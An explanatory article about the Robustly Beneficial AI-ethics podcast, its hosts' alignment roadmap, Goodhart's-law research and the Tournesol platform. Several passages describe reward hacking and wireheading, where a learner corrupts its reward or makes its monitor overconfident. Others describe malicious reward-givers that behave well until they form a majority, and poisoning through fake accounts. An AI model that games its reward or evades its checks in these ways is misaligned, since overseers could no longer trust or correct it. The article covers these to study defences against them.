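# The Robustly Beneficial Podcast of Lê Nguyên Hoang and El Mahdi El Mhamdi

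## The podcast, its hosts and its episodes

The Robustly Beneficial Podcast was an English-language series of 23 episodes on the ethics and safety of artificial intelligence. Lê Nguyên Hoang, El Mahdi El Mhamdi and Louis Faucon, all from the Swiss technical university EPFL in Lausanne, made it around 2020. The hosts call algorithms "robustly beneficial" if they do good even when data are false, models are wrong, people attack the system or values are uncertain.

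In their description of Robustly Beneficial on the podcast directory iVoox, the hosts promised to discuss one paper a week, including its key ideas, its limits and some further research questions. Besides papers, they discussed a doctoral thesis, a blog post, a Netflix documentary and a course that two of them wanted to teach.

### The hosts, their wiki and their book

Hoang is a mathematician who became a science communicator. He earned a doctorate in applied mathematics in Montreal and held a research post at MIT before joining EPFL. He started his popular science site, Science4All, in April 2012, according to his biographical page *Lê Nguyên Hoang*. The site later grew into YouTube channels in English and French. Alongside the podcast, he also ran ZettaBytes, a channel of interviews with researchers. He later co-founded Tournesol, a platform on which people compare videos, and Polytechnique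 Insights' *Lê Nguyên Hoang* lists him as its president.

El Mhamdi defended his doctoral thesis, *Robust Distributed Learning* (El Mhamdi, 2020), at EPFL in March 2020, when the podcast was probably already running. The thesis is about training a model across many machines. Each machine proposes a change to the model, and a central computer usually averages the proposals. El Mhamdi proved that this standard arrangement is brittle. For example, if nine machines send the number 1 and a tenth sends 1,001, the average is 101, and whoever controls the tenth machine can put the average anywhere. He designed replacements for averaging that tolerate such contributions, whether they come from a software bug or a hacker. Hoang also worked on the problem, and EPFL lists both men among the co-authors of a 2020 paper on it, *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*.

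Faucon was a doctoral student in a different part of the university, in a laboratory that studies how people learn with computers, according to AMLD's *Louis Faucon*, a speaker page from EPFL's Applied Machine Learning Days conference. He researched teaching software that adapts to each student and improves itself from the data it collects, and presented the results in *Learning Analytics for Adaptive and Self-Improving Learning Environments for Inductive Teaching* (Faucon, 2021).

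The discussion group behind the podcast met regularly at EPFL and accepted anyone who asked to join. Its members also wrote a public wiki, the Robustly Beneficial wiki, with the three hosts as its main authors. The four parts of its front page cover why AI ethics is becoming critical, how current AI works, why safety is harder than it looks, and how one might solve the problem. The front page directs newcomers to a page on AI risks and then to one on YouTube, which it describes as arguably the most important case in AI ethics at the time. The wiki also has pages of suggested research for fourteen occupations, from economists to medical doctors. Most of the rest of the wiki was still unfinished when the front page was written. The hosts numbered their episodes RB1 to RB23 and linked to wiki pages only in the show notes for RB4 to RB9.

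Hoang and El Mhamdi published their book *Le fabuleux chantier : rendre l'intelligence artificielle robustement bénéfique* (EDP Sciences, 2019, 296 pages) before most, perhaps all, of the episodes. In it they argued that making AI robustly beneficial was already urgent, and they presented it at EPFL on 28 November 2019. EPFL promised an English edition for 2020 (*In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI*), but it does not seem to have appeared. The wiki's authors described it as pending, and Hoang later wrote that a translation was "hopefully forthcoming". Hoang (2020) used the intended English title, *The Fabulous Endeavor*, for a conference talk.

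### Recommender systems, objective functions and alignment

YouTube matters so much here because its recommender algorithm chooses which videos to show each user. When the book came out, EPFL said that about 70% of the videos people watched on the site came from recommendations rather than searches.

To choose between videos, such an algorithm needs an objective function, a quantity that engineers build it to maximize or minimize. Vendrov and Nixon write that the usual choices in the most popular recommender systems include clicks and time spent, because both are easy to measure and improve. Neither measures whether the user will be glad the next morning to have watched the video. Suppose a user has a 40% chance of clicking on a cooking lesson and would watch it for 5 minutes, and has a 20% chance of clicking on a filmed quarrel and would watch it for 15. An algorithm that maximizes clicks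 would recommend the lesson. One that maximizes watch time would recommend the quarrel, because its expected watch time is 3 minutes and the lesson's is 2.

Alignment means closing that gap by making the goals an algorithm pursues match what people want, or would want on reflection. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The wiki changes this to what we would *really* want, which is a harder target because a person can want to watch the next video at two in the morning and also wish they didn't want to.

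### The episodes

The subjects of the first three episodes, RB1 to RB3, are unknown because the iVoox listing starts at RB4 and the podcast's Apple Podcasts page shows only the last six. The other twenty episodes total almost exactly 14 hours.

| No. | Subject | Work discussed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| RB1–RB3 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| RB4 | Studying long-term effects | Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), *Focusing on the Long-Term* | 35:32 |
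| RB5 | Learning preferences from comparisons | Maystre's EPFL thesis (2018) | 39:07 |
| RB6 | Autonomous weapons | Kott and Stump (2019), *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*; two videos | 37:13 |
| RB7 | Reinforcement learning | The MuZero paper (2019) | 46:46 |
| RB8 | A roadmap to robustly beneficial AI | Hoang (2018), *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment* | 50:33 |
| RB9 | User-driven ethics | *WeBuildAI* (2019) | 51:16 |
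| RB10 | Misinformation on social media | Video series by SmarterEveryDay | 44:28 |
| RB11 | Safety through debate | *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) | 29:44 |
| RB12 | Ethics of clinical trials | Seven works, mostly on adaptive trials | 37:07 |
| RB13 | Security and privacy | Papernot (2018), *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* | 36:44 |
| RB14 | Contact tracing | DP-3T white paper; cartoon by Nicky Case | 38:44 |
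| RB15 | AI against Covid-19 | Blog post by Jürgen Schmidhuber | 1:02:08 |
| RB16 | Verifiable claims about AI | *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) | 48:07 |
| RB17 | Philosophy and complexity | Aaronson, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* | 1:04:06 |
| RB18 | Diversity and polarisation | Bail and colleagues (2018) | 18:20 |
| RB19 | Ethics of AI | *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry | 38:37 |
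| RB20 | Views on vaccination online | Johnson and colleagues (2020) | 25:52 |
| RB21 | Computable philosophy | Course proposal by Hoang and El Mhamdi | 51:57 |
| RB22 | Reaching agreement | Aaronson, *The Complexity of Agreement* | 28:07 |
| RB23 | *The Social Dilemma* | Netflix documentary; Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020) | 55:26 |

Neither listing gives exact dates, but the works discussed help to estimate them. The hosts linked to a March 2020 news story for RB12, and RB23 is about *The Social Dilemma*, which Netflix released that September. If they published an episode every week at the start, RB1 dates from around the beginning of 2020. They probably slowed down later, because at a weekly pace they would have reached RB23 by early summer.

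### The pandemic episodes

The Covid-19 pandemic began partway through the series, and several episodes were about it. In RB12 the hosts discussed an old problem in medical statistics, just as the World Health Organization was starting a very large trial of four possible treatments. A conventional trial of two treatments splits patients evenly between them until the end, which helps show clearly which one works but gives half the patients the worse one. Mathematicians call this a conflict between exploring (trying an option to learn about it) and exploiting (using the option that looks best so far).

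Suppose doctors have 200 patients and two drugs. Drug A cures 60% of those who take it and drug B cures 40%, but the doctors don't know this. Splitting the patients evenly would cure 100 on average, while giving everyone drug A would cure 120. If the doctors first try each drug on 20 patients, they can give the remaining 160 whichever did better, tossing a coin if there is a tie. They will then pick A about nine times in ten and cure about 113 patients on average. With only five test patients per drug, they pick A just 73% of the time, and the average drops to 109.

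The switch can be gradual. William Thompson proposed in 1933 that each new patient's chance of getting a treatment should equal the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. If A has cured 7 patients out of 10 and B has cured 4 out of 10, and the doctors began with no opinion about either drug, that probability is about 90% for A. The next patient therefore has about a 10% chance of receiving B, and that chance changes as more results come in.

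The trial loses precision. The typical chance error in the measured difference between the drugs is about 7 percentage points with 100 patients on each, but nearly 12 with 180 on A and 20 on B. The true difference is 20 points, so the lopsided trial will often fail to settle which drug is better. That could be a worthwhile tradeoff for a rare disease, where most of the patients who will ever need the drug may be in the trial. It's much less clear that it is for a pandemic, because the patients outside the trial vastly outnumber those inside and depend on a clear answer. Trial designers have mostly stayed with the conventional method. Villar, Bowden and Wason observed in 2015, in a passage the hosts copied into Robustly Beneficial's show notes, that mathematicians constantly cite clinical trials as the motivation for this theory but that hardly anyone had used it to run one.

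RB14 was about contact tracing by phone. The obvious way to build such a system is to have every phone report its encounters to a central server, which then holds a map of who met whom. DP-3T, a protocol that researchers at EPFL and other universities published in spring 2020, avoids creating that map. In its simplest version, the steps are these:

1. Each phone holds a secret key and replaces it every day by applying a one-way function to the old one: tomorrow's key is H(today's key). Anyone with today's key can compute the later ones, but nobody can work backwards to the earlier ones.
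2. From the day's key the phone generates a batch of random-looking identifiers and broadcasts them over Bluetooth, changing to a new one every few minutes. At one per quarter of an hour, that makes 96 a day.
3. Phones nearby store the identifiers they receive, with the day and the signal strength, and keep them to themselves.
4. A user who tests positive can, with a code from the health authority, upload the key for the first day on which they were contagious. The phone then starts again with a fresh key.
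5. Every other phone downloads the uploaded keys, regenerates the identifiers and checks them against its own store. A match of sufficient length and closeness produces a warning on that phone.

The server thus receives some keys of infected people but no information about whom they met. However, someone who met only one person on a given day can guess who set off the warning, as with almost any form of contact tracing. And once a key is public, a person with Bluetooth receivers around a city could link that infected user's broadcasts and follow their movements over the contagious days. Epidemiologists also don't get a map of contacts, which would have been useful to them.

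The hosts started RB15 from a blog post by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber and went well beyond it. According to their timecodes, they spent about 8 minutes of the hour on drug discovery, perhaps what most people would expect from the title "AI vs COVID19". They spent 7 minutes on analysis of whole populations and 13 on assessing the risk to individuals. In the last half hour, they discussed "computational thinking" and returned to recommender systems, the algorithms that decide what people see.

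### Philosophy and computing

RB17, the longest of the listed episodes, was about an essay by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Philosophers have often asked whether a machine could do something in principle. Aaronson argued that they should also ask how much time and memory it would need. Computational complexity theory studies these requirements, and its central distinction is between those that grow as a power of the problem's size and those that grow exponentially. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

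One of his cases is an objection to the Turing test, which a machine passes if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. According to the objection, a machine could pass by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and nobody would say that such a machine understands anything. But the table would be too large to build. Even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms. A program that fits into a real computer and passes the test must therefore be doing something other than looking up replies. This removes the easiest reason for thinking that the program cannot understand, though it doesn't prove that it does.

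On the Robustly Beneficial wiki, the hosts described Bayesianism, the rule of revising probabilities as evidence comes in, as arguably the ideal way for a machine with infinite computing power to learn. Real machines have to approximate it, and they held that complexity theory is needed to understand the gap between the ideal and the approximation.

For RB19 they read the philosopher Vincent Müller's entry on AI and robotics in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. In this survey, Müller separates questions about AI as a tool that people make and use (surveillance, manipulation, bias, jobs) from questions about AI systems as possible moral agents.

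In RB21, Hoang and El Mhamdi presented their course, "computable philosophy", to Faucon. Its topics included how laws relate to algorithms, why machines have to learn, how to reason with probabilities, fairness, and privacy. The idea follows from their book, in which, EPFL reported, they wanted ethical questions restated in computational terms. Fairness is a good test of this approach. Two reasonable-sounding requirements are that a risk score mean the same thing in two groups of people and that its errors fall equally on both. In 2016, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that no imperfect score can meet both requirements when the underlying risk differs between the groups, but their proof does not settle which one to relax.

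## What the hosts meant by robustly beneficial AI

Hoang and El Mhamdi based *Le fabuleux chantier* on the claim that recommender systems already influence what billions of people watch and read, which makes AI safety urgent whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence. When EPFL interviewed them, El Mhamdi discussed the common worry that nobody will be able to switch off an advanced AI. He said that millions of people already can't switch off their smartphones, because the apps learn how to keep them attached. People do lose hours to their phones this way, although the comparison is loose because a phone doesn't stop its owner from pressing the button.

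El Mhamdi also complained that computer scientists leave ethical dilemmas to ethicists, who hand them back, while algorithms settle them by default. If someone asks YouTube whether climate change is a hoax, YouTube has to rank some video first. The hosts therefore wanted to put ethical questions in a form that a computer can act on. For example, "Which videos are harmful?" has to become a number for each video, plus a rule for what to do when people disagree about the number. They called this "philosophy with a deadline", a phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

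### Beneficial and robustly beneficial

An algorithm can do good on the day engineers test it and harm a month later. Hoang (2020), in *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*, listed eight things that alignment has to survive:

- bugs
- flawed models of the world
- reward hacking, where an algorithm earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend
- biased data
- unforeseen side effects
- conditions that have changed since training
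- deliberate attacks
- moral uncertainty

The last of these, moral uncertainty, differs from the others because nobody is sure what the goal should be, whereas a bug makes a program miss a known goal. On the Robustly Beneficial Wiki, the hosts concluded that algorithms must be able to reason about their own ignorance and ask for a second opinion. Hoang also argued that a system is often only as robust as its weakest part, so he wanted a plan that covered every step from collecting data to acting on it.

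### The roadmap in RB8

RB8 was about that plan, which Hoang first drafted in 2018 and revised in February 2020. The plan splits alignment into five jobs and gives each to an imaginary program with a person's name, from Alice to Erin, working in reverse alphabetical order. Suppose a new parent has just watched a video about the measles vaccine, and YouTube has to choose the next one.

Erin collects the data: what this parent has watched, what other people have posted and rated, and perhaps measurements from outside the platform, such as vaccination records. Some of it will be false. For example, a campaign may have created ten thousand accounts to praise a video about a fake cure. Hoang suggested digital signatures, which show where data came from, and storage across many computers, so that nobody can secretly alter it. Neither measure ensures that the data is true. Collecting more data also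 reduces people's privacy, which he described as a major challenge.

Dave uses Bayes' rule to work out what is probably going on. Suppose a thousand near-identical posts appear overnight, all claiming that the vaccine injured a child. If Dave put the chance of a coordinated campaign at 5% beforehand, and such a burst is 50 times more likely when there is one, the chance rises to about 72%. Dave should report both explanations, because the posts still have a 28% chance of being honest. Real cases have far too many possible explanations to list, so Dave has to approximate. Hoang thought that the resulting report might be billions of pages long, which would make it hard for any human to check.

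Charlie scores how desirable each of these possible worlds is. Hoang thought it should base the scores on people's volitions, meaning what they would prefer to prefer, ideally if they were better informed and had thought for longer. Clicks are poor evidence of these. After all, most people's views on slavery have changed completely, and some of today's views will probably look as bad one day as past views on slavery do now. Since different people's scores will conflict, Charlie has to combine them, for example by taking the median.

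This looks like the weakest part of the plan. Nobody has data on what a wiser version of the parent would want, so Charlie's predictions are very hard to check. A Charlie that only reproduced its engineers' opinions could look much like one that worked. Hoang had a slightly different worry, that people would find their better selves' verdicts repellent and would need convincing. He settled for scores that are "good enough" to avoid catastrophes such as severe misinformation.

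Bob turns the scores into rewards for Alice. If Bob just passed on Charlie's average score, Alice could get a higher reward by corrupting the scoring, which AI researchers call wireheading. For example, letting fake ratings through could raise the reward just as finding better videos would. Hoang therefore wanted Bob to reward reliable data too, and perhaps to deduct something whenever Dave reports more uncertainty. But that deduction would give Alice an incentive to make Dave overconfident. To prevent this, Bob would have to measure how well the other programs work, which Hoang called an open problem.

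Alice then picks a video, sees what happens and adjusts to earn higher rewards in future. Hoang called Alice "the real danger", because the other four only advise. Even an Alice that is wrong once in a million times would make a thousand bad recommendations in every billion, and attackers would look for those cases. He wanted Alice to simulate the consequences before acting and to ask for help when unsure. He was doubtful about proposals to restrict what Alice can learn, including one El Mhamdi had worked on, because the companies with the most powerful algorithms won't adopt a safety measure that reduces performance too much.

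Each program would exist in many copies. With only one Bob, a crash would leave Alice with no rewards to learn from, and anyone who hacked Bob would control Alice. If Alice instead learns from the median of a hundred Bobs' rewards, a few hacked Bobs change very little. This is Byzantine resilience, the ability of a system with many parts to work correctly when some are faulty or malicious. The median stops helping once the attackers have a majority. Hoang described how malicious Bobs could behave well until the system had admitted enough of them to form one, then feed Alice infinite rewards.

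He warned that the roadmap was probably "full of gaps and false good ideas". He didn't know how to stop specialised Alices from competing at everyone's expense, or how much of the cost of alignment a small company should bear. He also hoped researchers could tackle the five jobs separately. That seems optimistic for Bob's job, which is largely to anticipate flaws in the other four.

### When a good measure goes bad

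Bob's difficulty is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The 2020 roadmap cited a draft by El Mhamdi, Hoang and a colleague on when this happens. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), the version eventually released, includes a complaint about the delay. El Mhamdi had been working at Google, and the two wrote that some of Google's reviewers would have accepted the paper if it had named other platforms but not YouTube.

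In their model, every candidate (such as a video or a whole recommender system) has a true value G that nobody can observe. People see only a measure M = G + ξ, where ξ is the error, and keep the top fraction α of candidates by M. El-Mhamdi and Hoang ask how M and G correlate among the kept candidates as α shrinks. If the correlation falls to about zero, further selection is useless, which they call the weak form of the law. In the strong form, the correlation becomes negative and further selection does harm.

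For most of the paper, they assume the error is independent of the value. The outcome then depends on how quickly large errors become rare. With normally distributed errors, the correlation fades too slowly to matter much. With a power law, under which an error twice as big is rarer only by some fixed factor, the correlation can turn negative.

In an example with invented numbers, half the videos on a site are good (G = 10) and half are worthless (G = 0). The chance that a video's error exceeds x is 1/x³, for any x of at least 1. Most errors are small, and M and G have a correlation of 0.985 across the whole site. To score above 20, a good video needs an error above 10, which has a chance of 1 in 1,000. A worthless one needs an error above 20, which has a chance of 1 in 8,000. So eight in nine of the videos that score above 20 are good. To score above 110, a good video needs an error above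 100 and a worthless one needs an error above 110, and those errors are almost equally rare.

| Minimum score | Videos that reach it | Share of these that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,800 | 89% |
| 40 | 1 in 38,000 | 70% |
| 110 | 1 in 1.1 million | 57% |
| 1,010 | 1 in 1 billion | 51% |

At the top, the winners are barely better than a random pick, because their scores come almost entirely from luck. Now suppose the chance of an error above x is e⁻ˣ instead. A worthless video always needs 10 more points of luck than a good one, so it is about 22,000 times less likely to clear the bar, however high the bar is. More than 99.99% of the winners are then good. The typical error is about the same size in both versions, which differ only in their rare, huge errors.

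El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for errors with thick tails: keep at least the top √(1/ρ² − 1) fraction, where ρ is the overall correlation. At ρ = 0.99, that is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require ρ = 0.99995, and recommender systems are far more selective than that. The rule is cautious, though. In the illustration, it would stop at about the top 17%, even though the top 1 in 1,800 are still mostly good. The problem can also disappear if the true values have a thicker tail than the errors, because when a few videos are enormously valuable, a huge score is probably deserved.

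The authors also simulated a user whose taste drifts towards whatever they have already watched, with a measure that underestimates the drift. Among 100,000 randomly drawn recommenders, the best one achieved a true satisfaction score of 56,539. The one that scored highest on the measure achieved a true satisfaction score of 986, although the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The authors rightly didn't consider this compelling evidence that the same thing happens in practice. The argument depends on whether the errors of real recommenders have thick tails, which neither the theorems nor the simulation can show.

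*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that error and value are independent, and changes the definitions. "Strong" now means that the true value falls to its minimum, and "weak" that it stays below its maximum. My invented site, where the winners' average value falls from nearly 10 to 5, would be strong in the 2024 sense but only weak in the 2025 one. The paper also adds a "benign" form, in which the correlation vanishes but the true value keeps rising, and proves that this happens with normal distributions as long as the goal varies more than the error.

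They found a case of strong Goodhart by making large errors more likely for candidates of low value, as might happen if the worst videos have the most misleading titles. The average value of the winners then shrinks in proportion to 1/mᵇ⁻¹, where m is the minimum score and a larger b means thinner tails. Doubling the minimum score divides the value by 4 if b = 3 and by 16 if b = 5. Thinner tails therefore make the outcome worse in this example, the opposite of the 2024 lesson. You need to know which candidates get the large errors as well as how rare those errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which draws on both papers, still uses "strong" in roughly the older sense.

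### The case for short-term alignment

Hoang (2020) made the strongest version of the book's claim in *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause*. He posted it on 10 February 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people debate how to do the most good with limited time and money. He argued that aligning the algorithms already in use was the greatest priority of the day, whether or not readers worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most things people can.

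Forum members usually judge a cause by its scale, neglect and tractability. For scale, Hoang pointed to YouTube's 2 billion users, who watch a billion hours of video a day. Measles killed 140,000 people in 2018 despite a vaccine, and he wrote that if better information had prevented even a tenth of those deaths, it would have saved tens of thousands of lives. A tenth is 14,000, and he didn't explain why a tenth was realistic. For neglect, he wrote elsewhere on the forum, as len.hoang.lnh, that he had talked to many people for about half an hour each and essentially all had admitted to overlooking the problem. This is weak evidence, since people tend to be polite in such conversations.

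He was least sure about tractability. He thought a near-perfect recommender was far out of reach, but that many small changes could help, and that Google, Facebook and Twitter had recently shown some willingness to make them. His own motive was long-term. He thought YouTube would interest scientists and politicians who were impatient with talk of AGI, and that the work would be good practice. He also suggested that recommenders might be harder to align than AGI, because researchers would have no AGI to help them.

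Commenters objected that Hoang hadn't compared his cause with any other. One accepted that it was plausibly worth working on, but pointed out that poor countries already had well-known solutions to many health problems, without any AI. Hoang replied by citing a Facebook experiment in which small changes to people's feeds altered what they posted within a week. He also said the impact of recommenders was very hard to quantify. The experiment supports his claim that feeds influence people, but it doesn't show how his cause compares with others.

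Hoang wanted an aligned recommender to promote vaccination, but also effective charities, concern for farm animals and long-term thinking. A commenter raised a more damaging objection, that this meant aligning YouTube with the forum's own values. Libertarians or socialists could make the same case for their favourite videos, and the average meat-eater probably doesn't want recommendations about animal suffering. The roadmap's partial answer is to work out what viewers would want on reflection and then combine their views fairly. But a fair procedure might not favour farm animals at all, and much of Hoang's case for the scale of the benefits assumes that it would.

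### From recommenders to large models

Before the book came out, its authors were fairly hopeful about the companies. Hoang told forum readers that the book urged Google and Facebook to organise research on AI ethics and to share their dilemmas. He said it also made a compelling argument that fighting AI progress is morally wrong, though he thought there was an equally compelling argument for the opposite view.

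Their tone had changed by 2022, when El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues released *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*. The 2023 revision calls for a moratorium on deploying and selling large AI models at scale, and for regulators to presume that such models break the law until their developers show otherwise. The paper's central argument is that a model can't be both highly accurate and secure if it learns from huge numbers of users who differ greatly and may be malicious.

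A small example shows part of the proof. Nine people send the number −1 and one sends +1, and one of the ten is malicious. If the malicious one sent +1, the honest average is −1. If the malicious one is among the nine, the honest average is about −0.78. An algorithm receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any answer it gives will be wrong by at least 0.11 in one of them. This error grows with the share of malicious users and with how far apart the honest numbers can be.

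For a model with a trillion parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, El-Mhamdi and colleagues put the unavoidable squared error at about a million. But a single user's contribution can have a squared length of a trillion, so the error itself is only about a thousandth of the contribution's length. Attackers might still do serious damage by concentrating the error on one topic, but the theorem doesn't show that they can. It limits what anyone can guarantee, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. The researchers didn't expect alignment to solve the problem either, since they knew of no reliable and robust way to achieve it.

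In 2025 both men worked on training language models. Companies commonly show people two answers and train the model towards the one those people prefer. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, tested this on six versions of Meta's Llama models and found that a training step sometimes lowered the preferred answer's score. They proved that, under mild assumptions, adding a comparison with a very small weight never narrows the gap between the two answers' scores. But both scores can still fall. For example, the preferred answer might drop from 10% to 8% and the rejected one from 5% to 2%, with the lost 5 points going to answers that nobody compared. The researchers warned that this could even give people a reason to lie about which answer they prefer.

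## Episodes on learning what people want and checking what AI does

Hoang's five-part roadmap requires a way to find out what people want. In RB5, the hosts had already discussed a practical method: showing people two options at a time and asking which they prefer. They read *Efficient Learning from Comparisons*, a 2018 EPFL thesis by Lucas Maystre. Most people find it easier to say which of two videos is better than to rate either out of ten. But a recommender system needs a score for every video, so the choices have to be converted into scores.

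### From choices to scores

The classic method is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, a relative of the ratings that chess players use. It gives each option a hidden score θ and assumes that a person chooses option 1 over option 2 with probability

exp(θ₁) / (exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂))

The chance depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

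To learn the scores, a program works backwards from people's choices and looks for the values that best explain them. Suppose a viewer picks a cooking lesson over a documentary in 3 comparisons out of 4, and the documentary over a filmed quarrel in 2 out of 3. The best fit puts the lesson 1.10 above the documentary and the documentary 0.69 above the quarrel. The lesson is then 1.79 above the quarrel, so the model predicts that the viewer would choose it 6 times in 7, although the viewer never compared the two. This greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 videos, but 99 well-chosen comparisons are enough to link them all.

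The model assumes that a person's preferences fit on a single scale. If the viewer also preferred the quarrel to the lesson, the preferences would form a circle, and the model would treat it as noise and pull the three scores together. The answers also depend on the question. The hosts linked RB5 to their wiki page on volition. Asking which video someone would recommend to others probably reveals more about their volition than asking which one they want to watch next.

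### Letting a charity's community vote

RB9 was about 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose community built its algorithm from comparisons. Its volunteer drivers take surplus food from donors to organisations that feed people. The nearest organisation may not be the neediest, so someone has to decide how much distance and need should count. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked donors, drivers, recipients and staff to decide.

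Each participant compared pairs of organisations that could receive a donation, which differed in factors such as driving distance, local poverty and the time since their last donation. A program learned a model of that person's preferences from the answers. Participants could also write down explicit rules, then keep either the rules or the learned model, whichever they thought represented them better. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the organisations, and the system combines the rankings by Borda count, which gives an organisation one point for each organisation ranked below it. Staff see the top of the combined list and make the final choice.

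Suppose three models rank a school first, a food pantry second and a shelter third, while two others rank the pantry first, the shelter second and the school third. The school gets 6 points, the pantry 7 and the shelter 2. The pantry wins because no model ranks it last, even though most models rank the school first.

Participants felt that their models represented them, and the researchers found that the algorithm distributed food more fairly than the staff had. Building it also exposed inconsistencies in the staff's decisions. These results are encouraging, but the participants were a small group who all cared about the charity, and the researchers knew their identities.

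### How long it takes to agree

RB22 was about whether honest people could talk until they agreed. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two perfect reasoners start with the same probabilities, their estimates must be equal once each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. This holds even if they have learned different things since they started.

Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* proves that the two can get to that point without an absurdly long conversation, although Aaronson set out expecting that they might need one. If they take turns announcing their current estimate of some quantity between 0 and 1, they will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. For example, a 75% chance of agreeing to within 0.25 takes at most 64 messages, and a 90% chance of agreeing to within 0.1 takes at most 1,000.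 These limits don't depend on how much either of them knows.

The proof uses the average of the squared estimates over all possible states of the world. As long as the two are likely to disagree by more than ε, each message raises that average by more than δε². Because the average can't exceed 1, disagreement of that size can't remain likely forever.

People who reasoned like this would have odd arguments. In one of Aaronson's examples, a man puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and a woman who has heard him out replies that it is 90%. She should expect him to move, on average, all the way to 90%. Aaronson concluded that lack of time to talk is not the main reason people disagree. Lack of computing power might still be, since his method for realistic reasoners takes an impractical number of steps. He thought the theory fails to match real arguments because it assumes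 that everyone starts with the same probabilities. He thought a child at Sunday school, for example, is acquiring starting beliefs rather than updating beliefs that all of humanity shares.

Two people can also agree on a wrong estimate. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), one of the questions Aaronson left open is under what conditions the agreed estimate is roughly correct. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies a version in which two agents tell each other which action they think is best. The value of agreeing falls exponentially with the amount of communication the problem requires, so the method suits problems that need little communication.

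Aaronson's result has two further limits for the hosts' purposes. It is about estimates, and two people who agree on everything a video will cause may still want different videos. It also assumes that people are honest. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Hoang wrote that he wanted to know how far honest reasoners could agree if a few malicious ones had infiltrated the group, but that he hadn't found time to study it.

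### Tournesol

Tournesol, the video platform Hoang co-founded, has to deal with contributors who want different things and some who may lie. He and a few friends built it in their spare time over about a year and set up a nonprofit to support it in April 2021, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*. All three podcast hosts co-wrote the platform's white paper. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) argued that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on uncontrolled data, and that the first step towards safe recommenders was a large, secure collection of human judgements.

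A contributor picks two YouTube videos and moves a slider towards the one that more people should see. They can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, such as reliability, clarity and whether a video encourages better habits, and can say how confident they are in each answer. They can't see how others voted, and they can keep their own comparisons private. The white paper favours comparisons over star ratings partly because star ratings might give a maths video with very rigorous reviewers a worse reliability score than a sloppier video with lenient ones.

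*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the software that has computed the scores since September 2023. The software first scores videos separately for each contributor, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry model to sliders from *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023). With Tournesol's settings, a single comparison with the slider halfway to one end puts two videos about 1.7 apart. A slider at the very end would alone imply an infinite gap, but the software assumes from the start that huge scores are unlikely, which reduces the gap to 10. Fageot and colleagues proved that doing better in a comparison never lowers a video's score, and that one new comparison, such as a misclick, has only a limited effect.

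Tournesol next puts different people's scores on the same scale because, as Hoang had pointed out in the roadmap, John's 5 may not mean the same as Jane's 5. It takes the 100 most active contributors who have enough trust as its reference and adjusts everyone else's scores to match theirs, using videos that both have scored.

It combines the scores by taking roughly the 20th percentile instead of the median. Suppose ten people with equal votes all give one video a score of 1, while another gets 3 from six of them and −3 from the other four. The second video has the higher median, but its 20th percentile is −3, so the first ranks higher. This favours videos that almost everyone finds acceptable over ones that a majority loves and a large minority hates.

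Much of the design limits what one person can do. Contributors get a trust score of 1 if they have an email address from a domain where fake accounts are hard to create, such as who.int, and they can then vouch for others. Someone with full trust passes on 0.13 by vouching for one person, and about 0.8 in total by vouching for a thousand fake accounts. The fake accounts can also vouch for one another, but Hoang and colleagues proved that one person's vouches can't add more than four times that person's own trust to the whole network.

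Accounts without any trust can still vote. If 20 fully trusted people and 1,000 untrusted accounts publicly rate the same video, the untrusted accounts share 4 votes, or 0.004 each. If there are only three untrusted accounts, each gets a full vote. One full vote can shift a video's combined score by at most about 10 points on a scale from −100 to 100. In simulations, tightening these limits made the results less accurate when most users were honest.

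### Tournesol's size and its critics

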